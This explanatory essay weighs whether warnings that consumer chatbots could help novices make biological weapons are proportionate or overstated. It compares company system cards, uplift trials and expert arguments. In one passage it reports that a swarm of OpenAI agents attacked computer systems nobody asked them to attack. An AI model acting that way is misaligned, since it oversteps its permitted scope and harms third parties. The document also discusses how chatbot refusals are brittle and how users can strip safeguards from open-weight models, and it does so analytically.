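# Does the AI safety community overstate the risk of catastrophe from consumer AI tools?

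## What is being claimed, and by whom

Since 2023, AI researchers, company executives and biosecurity specialists have warned that consumer AI tools could help someone kill a great many people, most likely with a biological weapon. These tools are chatbots and assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, that anyone can use free or by subscription with the maker's safeguards switched on. They run on large language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text of their own. Critics answer that the warnings are stronger than the evidence supports, and some add that the warnings distract from the ways chatbots already hurt people.

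### Safety researchers, doomers and biosecurity specialists

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, non-profits, funders and laboratory staff who work on preventing severe harm from AI. They disagree about how likely that harm is and what form it will take. Journalists often use "AI safety" more narrowly. In a report on a Berkeley event where campaigners coached online content creators, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) used the term for the cause of people who think superintelligent AI might lead to human extinction. Readers who learn the term from newspapers could easily assume that every safety researcher holds this view.

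"Doomer" is a label, usually hostile, for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause catastrophe or human extinction. One interviewee told TechTarget they had never heard anyone in AI safety call themselves a doomer. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the opening of an article written for MIT Technology Review in December 2025, applies the word to a small, influential group who warn of an existential risk, but says many of them would rather call themselves advocates for AI safety. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, used it dismissively when he said, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." The word lumps together people who think extinction is just likely enough to guard against and people who expect it, such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It leaves out researchers who describe their field as "AI ethics". They also want regulation, but they tend to regard talk of human-level AI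 as a distraction from harms AI is already causing.

Many of those who warn about biological risks from AI are biosecurity specialists, doctors and epidemiologists, not doomers or AI researchers. They worry that someone will deliberately start an epidemic, which could kill huge numbers of people without wiping out humanity. The physician Céline Gounder, for example, describes herself in *Anthropic report* (2026) as "very, very worried" and points to gaps in AI safety rules, in the screening of DNA orders and in federal rules for risky research. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina mentions one AI researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2030, and says she doesn't know whether it is accurate.

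The two worlds overlap in both funding and people. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, gathered more than 50 experts in Washington to discuss AI and biology. Its partner and funder was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk.

### Four claims

Much of the argument goes wrong because people run together four claims that need different evidence:

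1. A chatbot can let a novice cause mass casualties today.
2. AI companies can no longer rule this out.
3. Future models will make it possible.
4. AI may end humanity.

A novice, here and in the studies, is a person with little or no laboratory training.

Commentators make the claim about today more often than the companies do. For instance, Elgan (2026), citing an Anthropic report, wrote in *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI* that the use of chatbots to build weapons of mass destruction "is already happening". As Gounder notes, the biology cases in that report involved scientists, so they don't prove anything about novices.

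The companies first said that they could not rule out the danger. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it explained that its rules allowed it to apply a higher standard of protection "than we are sure is needed". Those rules set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards. The claims have since become stronger. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document setting out the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic judged that the model could give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wanted to make a known chemical or biological weapon.

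That is much stronger than "we cannot rule it out", but weaker than the claim about novices today. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic system card, gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a "basic technical background". Anthropic's judgement also describes what the model can do, whereas the public gets it with safeguards. *CB Threat Models* also reports that Anthropic concluded its April 2026 model had probably crossed the threshold, but rated the model's catastrophic risk from such weapons as "very low but not negligible".

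The forecast is harder to pin down because it concerns future models. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its coming models might soon give real help to people with little scientific background unless it took precautions. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, told Fortune (2025) that tests for such misuse would need "near perfection", and that even one failure in 100,000 would be too many. Several generations of models have appeared since that interview, so anyone who cites the warning now has to say whether it concerned those models or ones still to come.

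The usual argument for extinction risk concerns AI systems that become more capable than people and escape their control. It does not depend on a novice using a chatbot to make a pathogen, though biology is one possible means. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) (roughly, "The day AI gives birth to bioweapons") presents AI-designed weapons as one of the end-of-humanity scenarios that heads of AI companies warn about, then notes that quite a few scientists think present measures are enough. Those scientists may well be right about bioweapons, but what a student can do with a chatbot this year and whether a superhuman AI could escape control are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the other.

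The launch of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 shows how evidence for one claim comes to be used as evidence for another. The product could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* made the second claim in careful terms. It said the company would treat the product as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards. It called this step precautionary and said OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm.

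A day after the launch, Fortune ran a report by Nolan (2025) under a headline in which OpenAI warned "that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development". Nolan explained the "High" rating as meaning that the model *can* give novices meaningful help. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted the same passage of the system card but omitted the words about lacking definitive evidence. Readers of either headline would think OpenAI itself had said that the model can help people develop bioweapons.

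Nolan's article does include the caveat further down, and OpenAI's staff had helped to blur the point. Boaz Barak, a member of its technical staff, posted that "the risk is very real" but also that nobody could say for sure whether the model would enable a novice. He was describing an "unmitigated" ChatGPT Agent, one without the safeguards that customers would have. Specialists read the announcement more precisely. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised OpenAI for acting "even without definitive evidence of risk".

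The other side benefits from the same confusion. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found disappointing, and Sacks and a White House colleague took the disappointment as proof that the doomers had been wrong to expect human-level AI soon. It may have been, but disappointing progress toward human-level AI is not evidence either way about biological risk, and OpenAI had given the main reasoning version of GPT-5 the same "High" rating in biology, with the same caveat.

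### Four kinds of AI system

It also matters which AI a claim is about. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time, whether or not the public can use it, and the same model can be released in both consumer and restricted versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, describes two versions of a single underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A test of Mythos is therefore useful for learning what Fable could do if its safeguards failed, but it doesn't measure what an ordinary customer gets.

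Safeguards include refusals the company trains into the model, automatic filters (classifiers) that block dangerous exchanges, and account bans. These safeguards can also block beneficial work, because much of biology is dual use, meaning the same knowledge serves beneficial and harmful ends. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, reports a Google DeepMind researcher's remark that the information behind a vaccine can also be used to make a weapon.

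An open-weight model comes without that supervision, because its maker publishes the files and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The maker cannot monitor how people use the model, ban them or take it back, and users can remove its refusals. So even if the safeguards on ChatGPT or Claude work, AI with comparable abilities may be available without them.

Biological design tools, unlike chatbots, are specialist models trained on biological data such as gene or protein sequences, and their users are mostly experts. Participants at the Washington meeting summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) said that chatbots may enable more people to attempt something dangerous, while design tools may expand what a skilled group can do. NTI likewise separates help for beginners from help for experts. A frightening result from a design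 tool is weak evidence about consumer products, though it may be strong evidence about well-funded laboratories.

### From intent to mass harm

Between wanting to cause mass harm with a biological weapon and doing it lie several stages. Someone has to gain the knowledge, obtain the materials, succeed at the laboratory work, produce a sufficient quantity and release it, and has to escape detection all the while. If each *p* is the chance of getting through one stage, given success at the others before it, then the chance that an attempt succeeds is their product:

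P = p(knowledge) × p(materials) × p(laboratory work) × p(quantity) × p(release) × p(escaping detection)

Real attempts are messier, since people retry and work in groups, but the formula is enough to show what the two sides are arguing about. Suppose, for illustration, that a determined person already has a 50% chance of gaining the knowledge from libraries and the internet. An AI that made the knowledge certain would double the overall chance, which is the most that help with this stage could do. If another stage is nearly hopeless, the overall chance would still be tiny. An AI that raised the chance of success by half at each of four stages would multiply the overall chance by about five, so modest help at several stages can matter more than a lot of help at one. The formula covers a single attempt, so a tool that leads more people to try raises the expected number of successes without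 changing P.

Which stage holds people back is disputed. Barak argued in Nolan's article that materials are less of an obstacle in biology than in nuclear weapons, so safety depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill, which a model without safeguards could reduce. Several participants at the Washington meeting stressed equipment, materials and tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that come with practice and are hard to write down. Barak also considers laboratory skill scarce, so he and the participants disagree less about the obstacle than about whether written advice from a model can remove it. The answer also depends on the attacker. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports an analysis in which denying information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly cannot stop a state.

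Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better someone does at a task with AI than with the internet or other ordinary resources alone. A chatbot that gives a correct answer provides no uplift if a search engine would have given the same answer as fast. A study measures uplift at a particular stage, usually an early one, because work on a computer is cheaper and safer to test than work in a wet lab, where people handle living material and chemicals.

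A model can provide large uplift on one measure while results on another are poor. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's newest system card on an exercise in which teams that included specialists worked on research problems with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with an earlier model. No submission has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

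The evidence also goes out of date quickly. One participant at the Washington meeting pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and tested models from 2022. The Federation of American Scientists cautions against assuming that impressive output means real-world ability, or that today's bottlenecks will remain.

### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- Spring 2023: Open letters and television interviews carry extinction warnings into the mainstream, as TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* recounts.
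- June 2023: Researchers describe a classroom exercise in which students questioned chatbots about pandemics.
- October 2023: President Biden issues an executive order on AI.
- May 2024: Twenty-six nations agree to work on risk thresholds for AI that could help create biological weapons, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*.
- April 2025: Leading models outscore most human virologists on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), eWeek reports.
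- May 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, as a precaution.
- June 2025: OpenAI warns that its next models could help novices.
- July 2025: OpenAI rates ChatGPT Agent "High" in biology and chemistry.
- February 2026: Researchers publish a randomised trial of chatbot help for novices in a real laboratory.
- April 2026: Anthropic gives a preview of Mythos to about 150 organisations, by the count in TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026).
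- June 2026: Anthropic opens Fable 5 to the public and keeps Mythos 5 restricted.
- August 2026: Anthropic cuts Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but still bars virology and toxicology, reports Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.
- 1 September 2026: Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could help people with basic technical training make known weapons.
- 10 September 2026: Anthropic reports five cases of scientists using Claude for worrying biological research.
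- 9 November 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 to all users and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations.

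## The case that the alarm is proportionate

People who defend the alarm generally argue that biological attacks have been rare largely because they demand expertise, and that chatbots give patient, tailored expertise to anyone who asks. They reason that among hundreds of millions of users, some will want to kill on a huge scale, even if that wish is very rare, and a single successful attack could kill millions. Most don't claim that a novice could start a pandemic with ChatGPT today, but they argue that models improve faster than researchers can publish studies of them, so a government that waits for proof will act too late.

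Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the fullest case that the alarm is proportionate in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. Amodei sells the technology he warns about, but others outside the AI companies make much of the same case. They include Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that Esvelt co-founded.

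### Expertise as the barrier

Amodei argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. Exceptions include Bruce Ivins, a US biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Neither used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks this is because even they couldn't make or obtain one. He fears that a chatbot will give the "disturbed loner" the abilities of a trained virologist.

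Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history remains the anthrax letters, which killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". Amodei agrees that skilled people seldom want to, so these figures don't count against his claim. Testing it requires looking at people who did want to use a bioweapon and what stopped them.

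Past attacks and plots give mixed support to the argument that a lack of skill holds terrorists back from using biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from a Tokyo roof in 1993 and killed nobody, which fits the argument. But in 2018 an Islamic State sympathiser in Cologne made the poison ricin, and the German authorities stopped him after a tip from the CIA, so he failed for lack of secrecy rather than skill. Ricin doesn't spread from person to person, however, so his success in making it is weak evidence about pandemic agents.

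### What a chatbot adds

Amodei likens the help he has in mind to technical support. A person of average ability describes what went wrong, gets advice, tries again and comes back, perhaps for weeks or months. He argues that some key steps and a great deal of practical know-how were never on Google, so this kind of help also answers the sceptics who said in 2023 that everything a chatbot knew was already there.

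By mid-2025, he writes, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. If an untrained person's chance of completing a weapon was one in a million, tripling it makes it three in a million. The increase is alarming only if the starting chance was already worth worrying about, or if there is a similar increase at several stages.

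Controlled trials are the best evidence. The argument would be strong if novices with a chatbot completed several consecutive laboratory stages that novices with only the internet could not. It would be weak if they kept failing at the same points despite having current models and some practice in using them. Test scores are weaker evidence. Leading models outscored most human virologists on a benchmark that SecureBio helped to build, but a good answer on a test does not guarantee success in the laboratory.

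Expert opinion is plentiful but is even weaker evidence. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy percent thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The experts thought AI's main threat was that it lowers the barrier for less skilled people and states.

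### Rare intent and many users

The number of users matters because a tool almost everyone has will also reach the few who want to do terrible things with it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a chatbot has 500 million users and that one in ten million of them, or 50 people, would try to start an epidemic in a given year. If each has one chance in 100,000 of succeeding, the world should expect one success every 2,000 years. If the chatbot raises each person's chance to one in 1,000, the world should expect one every 20 years. The result depends on how many people would try and how likely each is to succeed, and nobody has measured either well.

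Amodei says the best objection is that people who could use a model to carry out a biological attack may not want to, but he calls this "very flimsy protection to rely on". Such an attack may well infect the attacker, is hard to aim at anyone in particular, and takes months of patience that most disturbed individuals don't have. It also doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. He would bet that no attack happens as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he argues that a motive this rare "only has to materialize once", that motives change, and that organised terrorists can be patient, as the 9/11 hijackers were.

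Court cases and companies' records of misuse could show whether such people exist and what they ask for. Anthropic's five cases of scientists, some with links to states, don't help much with that. Bettelheim and Owens quote the company as taking them as evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". Several quiet years in which anyone could run a capable model without safeguards would be real evidence against this part of the argument. Quiet years with safeguards on are harder to interpret, since the safeguards may have prevented the harm.

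### The harm from one success

Amodei thinks a major attack could kill millions because contagious agents spread on their own, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organised across whole populations. Inglesby has made a similar point for years. In his Senate testimony of November 2023, *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, he singled out the dangers that AI would make it easier to bring back viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories, and would help someone create an entirely new agent capable of starting a pandemic.

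Esvelt (2026) argues in *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid* that medicine would not save us. Vaccines and drugs work well against "blind evolution", he says, but they "will fail miserably against a competent attacker" who can see them and design around them. He points to the Soviet Union, whose secret programme employed tens of thousands of researchers and produced a weaponised strain of smallpox.

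Because of the word "competent", Esvelt's argument applies most clearly to states and expert groups. The loner in Amodei's essay is far less capable than a person who can design a pathogen to defeat a vaccine, and less capable still than a programme with tens of thousands of staff. The argument applies to novices only if AI can supply the design skill as well as the laboratory skill, which is a much stronger claim than saying it can help them copy a known pathogen. Existing vaccines might still do a lot of good against a known virus.

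Past pandemics show that a contagious agent can kill millions. A defence that works against any pathogen, such as cleaner indoor air or good protective equipment, could weaken this part of the case if it were in place before an attack. Amodei supports work on both but expects the attacker to keep the advantage for now.

### Models improve faster than the evidence

One argument for alarm is that the risk should be judged by where the models are heading, not by what they can do today. Amodei complains that sceptics keep retreating, first claiming that chatbots added nothing to Google, then that they could offer theory but not help with a whole project. He thinks most such objections come from failing to see how fast the technology is moving. Anthropic's own assessments did become graver between May 2025 and September 2026, though tests by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

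In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues by analogy with hacking. Warnings about AI and hacking had sounded speculative until Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed that frontier models posed real risks to computer security, and he believes "that biological risks may soon follow". The precedent is a good reason not to dismiss a warning because it sounds far-fetched, but it is a poor guide to timing, because a model can find and exploit a software flaw entirely on a computer, while growing a virus requires a person to do physical work. If several generations of models scored higher and higher on tests while novices in laboratories did no better, the rising scores would stop being a reason for alarm.

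### Why a failed attempt reassures them so little

People who think the alarm is proportionate are not reassured by results that sceptics find comforting, such as a laboratory trial of February 2026 in which novices with chatbots did not clearly outperform novices without them on the main measure. One reason is that the trial used models from mid-2025, and more capable ones were on sale by the time the results appeared. Participants at a Washington meeting organised by the Federation of American Scientists treated the lack of up-to-date evidence as the main obstacle to reducing the risk.

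A trial in which every participant fails also can't rule out a low success rate. Suppose 100 novices attempt a laboratory task with a chatbot's help and all fail. By a standard rule of thumb, the "rule of three", the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% (three divided by the number of attempts). Even 3% would be appalling for a pandemic weapon. However, that rate is for only one task, and an attacker has to complete several.

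A flawed answer from a chatbot doesn't end an attempt if the user can report the failure and ask what to try next. A determined user may also keep trying for longer than volunteers in a study, who stop when it ends.

These are fair points, but they can make the alarm impossible to refute. If people who make this argument treat a success as confirmation but blame a failure on an old model or a small trial, no experiment can count against it. They should say in advance what would change their minds. A sensible candidate would be a series of larger trials, on models without safeguards, in which novices gained nothing from one generation to the next.

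### Acting before there is proof

After scientists used AI to produce novel viruses, Guerra (2026) argued in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that several layers of defence should be in place before AI-enabled bioweapons become "undeniably advanced—or worse, demonstrably effective". The scientists used specialist models, not chatbots, but her argument about timing doesn't depend on those viruses, because only an attack would prove conclusively that somebody can carry one out.

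Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, asks for clear triggers, agreed before a crisis, that oblige people to act. Amodei says action is urgent because Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in that time AI can go "from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses". By "country of geniuses" he means a vast number of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel laureate.

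Acting early also has drawbacks. Amodei wrote in June that rules drafted in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because early measures may prove useless, but waiting may leave people exposed. The report sets out the evidence for governments and recommends no particular policy.

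Whether waiting means acting too late depends on how long each measure takes. A company can tighten a chatbot's filters in days, so it can wait for somewhat better evidence first. Laws, stockpiles and better ventilation take years, and nobody can undo an open-weight release. The argument against waiting is therefore much stronger for slow preparations and irreversible releases than for restrictions on consumer products in general.

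### What they want done

The milder demands have little to do with chatbots. *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* (Williams, 2026) reports that executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have asked Congress to make suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their orders, which many now do only voluntarily. A bill before Congress, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require suppliers to check customers as well and keep records. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu. Screening would make sense even if chatbots were useless to attackers, which is why some sceptics support it too.

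Esvelt wants countries to prepare for an attack they may fail to prevent. In his 2022 paper *Delay, Detect, Defend*, he called for protective equipment and germicidal lighting that would work against any airborne pathogen. SecureBio tests AI models for dangerous biological knowledge and monitors wastewater for signs of new outbreaks. Monitoring can also produce false alarms. BioWatch, a US government programme to detect biological attacks on cities, has raised so many over harmless natural microbes that people lost trust in it, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

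In 2026, Inglesby has focused on government review. He told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know the most powerful models "are being reviewed for high-end national security risks". These reviews currently depend on voluntary consultations between the companies and federal officials.

Amodei's position has changed the most. In January he wanted companies to keep their safeguards, and he supported transparency laws and perhaps, soon, targeted rules on bioweapons. He worried that voluntary safeguards wouldn't last, because the filters that block dangerous biology account for close to 5% of what Anthropic spends to run some models, and a rival could save money by dropping them. By June he was calling for compulsory outside testing, modeled on aircraft safety, with government power to block a release. A framework that Anthropic (2026) published that month combines testing requirements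 for developers with public investment to make a biological attack harder to carry out.

Then in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on the industry to improve the capabilities of its models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Neither reason concerned biology, so anyone who cites his call for a slowdown as evidence about chatbots and bioweapons is using it to support a point he didn't make.

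Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wants the law to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports. Amodei still rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", and in January he criticised "doomerism" as a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk.

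Mowshowitz (2026), one of the more alarmed members of the AI safety community, calls the safety standard that Anthropic holds up for others to match "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He objects that the company is racing towards superintelligence while asking everyone to be careful. Yet he is not especially alarmed about the chatbots people can use now, and grants that for today's systems "safeguards do solve most of the problems" in practice.

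## The case that the alarm is overstated

Most people who think the alarm is overstated accept that biological weapons are dangerous, but doubt that chatbots add much to the danger or that restricting chatbots is a good way to reduce it. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. "The risk of bioweapons is real," they write, and terrorists will probably find some use for chatbots, as people in most fields do. But they don't think this makes bioterrorism an AI risk "any more than it is an internet risk".

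Skeptics argue that most of what a chatbot can tell someone about pathogens is already online, and that learning it is only an early step in making a weapon. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which a chatbot can't supply. Controls on materials and equipment work against every attacker, including those who don't use AI. They conclude that these controls deserve the effort that now goes into restricting models.

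### What the studies showed in 2024

The scientific case relies heavily on a literature review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024). Its authors include staff of the AI companies Cohere and Mistral as well as academics at Stanford, MIT and Princeton. The paper examines whether a chatbot could help an attacker with information and planning, and whether a biological design tool could help an attacker invent a new toxin or pathogen.

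The earliest of four chatbot studies was a 2023 classroom exercise in which small groups of students without scientific training questioned chatbots. The researchers concluded that the technology would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but they never checked what the same students could have found online. Trials by the RAND Corporation and OpenAI made that comparison and found no statistically significant advantage from using a chatbot. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without publishing how many people took part.

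Peppin and colleagues make two criticisms of this research. First, it assumes that better access to information leads to more successful attacks, which they say nobody had tested. They knew of no study connecting what people learn from a chatbot with how well they do at any later stage of an attack, and they cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and materials. Second, they criticize the methods, because groups were small, companies left out important details, and the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four studies.

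"The Reality of AI and Biorisk", a 2024 paper, concluded that the chatbots and biological design tools of the time did not "pose an immediate risk". It also called it "irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility that AI could raise the risk of biological harm, and it drew no conclusion about future models.

Peppin and colleagues' criticism of the methods weakens their own conclusion as well as the warnings. A trial with a few dozen participants can easily miss a moderate benefit, so "no statistically significant uplift" doesn't mean that the chatbot was useless. They are not always careful about this, writing that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, though their table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

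The figure of 30,000 doesn't settle much either. One of its sources, Esvelt, is far more alarmed than they are. If we are protected because few people have the skill, a tool that gave the skill to more people would be dangerous, and the four studies did not establish whether chatbots do that.

### What companies and researchers have found since

The four studies tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models of that generation. Peppin and colleagues report that OpenAI had already judged in 2024 that its newer o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, though it still couldn't make up for a beginner's lack of laboratory skill.

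*How to Solve AI Biosecurity*, an online essay responding to the review, says that OpenAI later reversed itself. By April 2025, the company had decided that its models were approaching its "High" rating for biological risk. "Reversed" is too strong, because OpenAI had made a new judgement about new models. Three months later, it still said it had no definitive evidence of meaningful help to novices.

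The results for trained people have changed more. Anthropic's own studies found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave people with doctorates little help, Claude Opus 4 a meaningful amount, and Claude Opus 4.5 nearly enough to cross the company's threshold. By September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could help people with only a basic technical background. The review is therefore out of date about trained people, but it may still be right about novices, since the laboratory trial of February 2026 was inconclusive.

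The review's account of design tools is also out of date. Peppin and colleagues described brittle systems that often failed at their core tasks and lacked the data to improve quickly. Scientists have since used specialist models to produce novel viruses. They needed expertise and a laboratory, which is consistent with the review, but the tools are clearly more useful than they were.

### The marginal-risk test

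Marginal risk, the counterpart of uplift for society as a whole, is the risk that a technology adds beyond what people could already do with a search engine, a textbook or a knowledgeable colleague. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing it. The paper is about open-weight models, but the reasoning applies to any chatbot.

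Email fraud, one of their examples, shows how the steps work. The numbers here are invented.

1. *Identify the threat.* A criminal sends emails that pose as a bank and ask for passwords.
2. *Establish the existing risk.* Without AI, the criminal sends 1,000 emails a day, and 2% of the people who see one fall for it.
3. *Establish the existing defences.* Spam filters stop 95% of the emails, so 50 arrive and one person a day loses a password.
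4. *Estimate the marginal risk.* A chatbot writes more convincing emails, and now 3% of readers fall for them. That makes 1.5 victims a day, of whom the chatbot accounts for only half a victim.
5. *Ask how easily defences can improve.* If email providers respond with filters that stop 99%, only 10 emails arrive and the number of victims falls to 0.3 a day, lower than before the chatbot.
6. *State the assumptions.* All of this assumes that the criminal still sends 1,000 emails. If the chatbot makes it possible to send 10,000, three people a day fall for them even with the better filters.

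Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, including the one on biosecurity. They stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show by itself that open models have made the world more dangerous.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk, because open models made such images much easier for amateurs to produce and defences were poor. They found a low marginal risk for the automated search for software flaws, but said this depended on defenders keeping better access to the tools. Mythos Preview, Amodei's example from hacking, shows how quickly such a finding can become outdated.

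A model can also become more dangerous after its release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) agrees that models should be compared with existing tools, but notes that users can retrain an open-weight model in ways that weaken its safeguards, so a comparison made on release day doesn't settle how much harm will follow. It recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a new evaluation. It also finds that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically, nearly three years after Kapoor and colleagues asked for it.

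The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose each new model makes a task 10% easier than the one before. Every release would pass a test that compared it only with its predecessor, yet after ten releases the task would be about 2.6 times as easy. Anyone using the test to argue that a new model is harmless should compare how easy the task is with that model to how easy it is with no chatbot, as well as with last year's.

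### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor favour "resilience" over "nonproliferation" as a way of dealing with dangerous uses of AI. Nonproliferation means limiting who can get powerful models, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight releases. Resilience means making society better able to prevent, withstand and recover from harm, whoever causes it and whatever tool they use.

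"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that training models to refuse misuse has proved "extremely brittle" and that this weakness is inherent. One reason is that a model usually can't tell what its user is up to. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster. The paper favours fighting email fraud with filters, secure browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, it would put the main defences at the points where someone has to buy materials or order DNA.

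They also think nonproliferation will fail, because many organisations know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling. They estimate that publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. An effective limit would require controlling open-weight models and perhaps the publication of research. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and occasional military force, even with enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck. A society that relied on restricting AI would be badly exposed once the restrictions failed.

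In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that by "normal" they didn't mean to trivialise the task of adapting to AI, and that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title. They now say that the transition won't be "smooth by default", and that poorly defended institutions such as hospitals and schools are at real risk from hackers.

Much of this is persuasive about open-weight models but less so about consumer chatbots. Almost everyone has a legitimate reason to ask for a persuasive email, but few people need detailed help with dangerous viruses, so a filter can refuse the virus requests without knowing who is asking. Anthropic kept Fable 5's blocks on virology and toxicology when it loosened the rest. This suggests that a company can refuse the riskiest requests without blocking most biologists, although the blocks do hinder virologists.

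Biology is also harder to defend than software, because nobody can quickly send out a fix for the human immune system. Narayanan and Kapoor's best examples of resilience come from computer security, where defenders can use the attackers' tools to find flaws and then send out fixes. For biology they rely mainly on prevention: screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These are good ideas, but few are fully in place, and the MIT study that Amodei cites found large gaps in DNA screening. Until screening works, safeguards on chatbots provide part of the missing protection, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access to advanced systems "might be helpful in the short run".

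Resilience measures can do harm too, but to people outside the AI companies. In *America Can't Afford AI Biosecurity Theater*, Marrogi (2026) agrees that biosecurity is important but argues that the legislation AI companies are promoting would harm the biotech industry.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a direct response to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, disputes its premise. The response accepts that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but argues that AI won't necessarily keep behaving like earlier technologies. Yet it allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may still be correct, because it would be dangerous for a country facing an abnormal technology to slow its own defences. People who disagree about where AI is heading can therefore agree on much of what to do about biology.

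Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk* argues that someone without expertise, equipment and the ability to run experiments probably couldn't create a novel weapon even with AI, and that someone with all three wouldn't need AI. This leaves out people in between, such as those with a science degree and some laboratory experience. They may benefit most from a chatbot's help, and Anthropic's recent findings concern people like them. The argument also covers only novel weapons, and copying a known one takes less skill.

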